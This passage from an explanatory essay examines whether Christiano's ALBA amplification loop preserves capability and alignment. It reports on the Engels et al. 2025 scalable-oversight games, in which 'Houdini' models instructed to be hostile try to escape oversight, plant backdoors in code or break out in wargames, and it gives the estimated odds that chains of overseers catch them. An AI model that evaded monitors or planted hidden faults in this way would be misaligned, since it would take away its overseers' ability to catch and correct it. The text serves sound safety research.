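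This seems a serious objection to a fixed model imitating a huge tree of people, each of whom works for a day. The objection is weaker against ALBA, which learns permanently because it trains a new agent in every round. Byrnes said in a comment that the argument does not cover systems that gather data and retrain in a loop, and that such systems might or might not work. A defender of the objection could still answer that each round can teach only what the previous agent could work out and recognize as right.

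A commenter on Byrnes's first post replied that a language model had probably just solved an open problem in mathematics, so the case against such systems might prove too much. The evidence for this objection became much stronger within months. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that month, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the solutions of hard problems. The release included a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the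 company's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Experts had tried to settle both questions for decades, so the proofs show that AI isn't limited to the level of the people whose writing it learned from, at least in mathematics where a computer can check the result. Byrnes's narrower claim about amplification remains open, because the companies haven't described how they trained the systems in enough detail to tell whether amplification was responsible.

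These results also come from mathematics, where Lean can check whether a proof is valid regardless of how persuasive it seems, just as the rules of Go determine who won. No comparable check exists for a transport policy or a plan for alignment research, where a wrong answer can look right to every available judge. The loop may still work there, but its progress depends on how much better the model judges with extra time and on whether the model's remaining mistakes are random.

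Assumption (k) has held up very well where something outside the model determines what is correct. AlphaGo Zero confirmed both halves of the assumption within two years of ALBA. Where the model's own judgment is the only guide, the evidence is real but more modest. Models have become safer in conversation and better at writing proofs in natural language, usually with human labels used somewhere near the start. No one knows how many rounds of this kind of training can run before the model stops improving.

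### Does alignment survive the loop?

ALBA's safety depends on every overseer in its chain being aligned and stronger than the agent it trains. Constitutional AI didn't meet this condition even at the first step. The model that criticized the wifi answer was the same one that had given it, so it could recognize harm but didn't avoid it. Bai and colleagues wrote that using AI to supervise more capable AI might work if the supervisor's ability keeps pace and the supervisor stays aligned, but their experiment didn't test this.

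Later proposals include a more explicit check. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which a model learns to imitate a person who can consult that same model. The person and the model together supply the answers to imitate and also oversee the model as it changes. No published training run appears to have done this over many rounds while showing that each overseer was aligned.

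Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well a chain of overseers might do. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" that wants to escape oversight. From the results, they worked out how skill in each role grows with a model's general ability, using ratings from a public ranking of chatbots. If the Guard's skill rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

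1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

They then calculated what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which became the trusted overseer of the next. The chain succeeds only if every Guard wins, so its chance of success is the product of the Guards' chances of winning.

An invented example shows that steps can be too small as well as too large. Suppose a Guard has a 600-point lead over a Houdini of the same general ability, each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill, and the final Houdini is 600 points more able than the first Guard. In a single step, the two advantages cancel out and the Guard wins half the time. With three steps of 200 points, each Guard keeps a 400-point lead and wins 91% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds about 75% of the time. With ten steps, each Guard wins about 96% of the time, but all ten win only about 65% of the time.

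For a final Houdini 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, Engels and colleagues made these estimates, using the best number of steps in each game:

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue for opposite ones | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
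| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The rates were lower still for stronger Houdinis. Adding steps helped only where the Guard had the advantage over an equally able Houdini. Otherwise, a single step seemed best, so bootstrapping didn't help.

In most of the debate tests, more capable models were better judges but not more persuasive debaters, so greater capability helped the overseer. In Backdoor Code it hurt the overseer, mainly because stronger models were more likely to plant a fault that worked, though their working faults were no harder to spot.

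These figures show that an overseer can't count on catching a stronger model that is already working against it, even with several intermediate models to help. They are not estimates of how often ALBA would fail, because Engels and colleagues ran only single steps and calculated the rest from fitted lines, treating the steps as independent. The researchers also instructed the Houdinis to be hostile, whereas ALBA is meant to train each agent so that it never becomes hostile.

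The distillation step may also add development time. In the discussion of Christiano's AlphaGo Zero post, one commenter considered a narrow version of the scheme that distils only through supervised learning that has been made safe. The commenter gave a 10% chance that developers could build a highly capable aligned agent this way in at most five times the time needed for an unaligned one, and a 60% chance for at most 100 times. These are one person's guesses, but Christiano's standard allowed almost no overhead.

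Leading developers nevertheless plan to have AI help oversee AI. Engels and colleagues class both Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan and Anthropic's recommended research directions from the same year as schemes for having weaker systems oversee stronger ones. Anthropic recommends the idea as a subject for research without committing to rely on it. Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, gives a central place to "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people judge an output nearly as well as if they understood all the system's reasons for it. The plan also includes monitoring and restrictions on access, to limit the harm if the model turns out to be misaligned anyway. ALBA's inductive argument has no such fallback, because a misaligned agent anywhere in the sequence helps train the next one.
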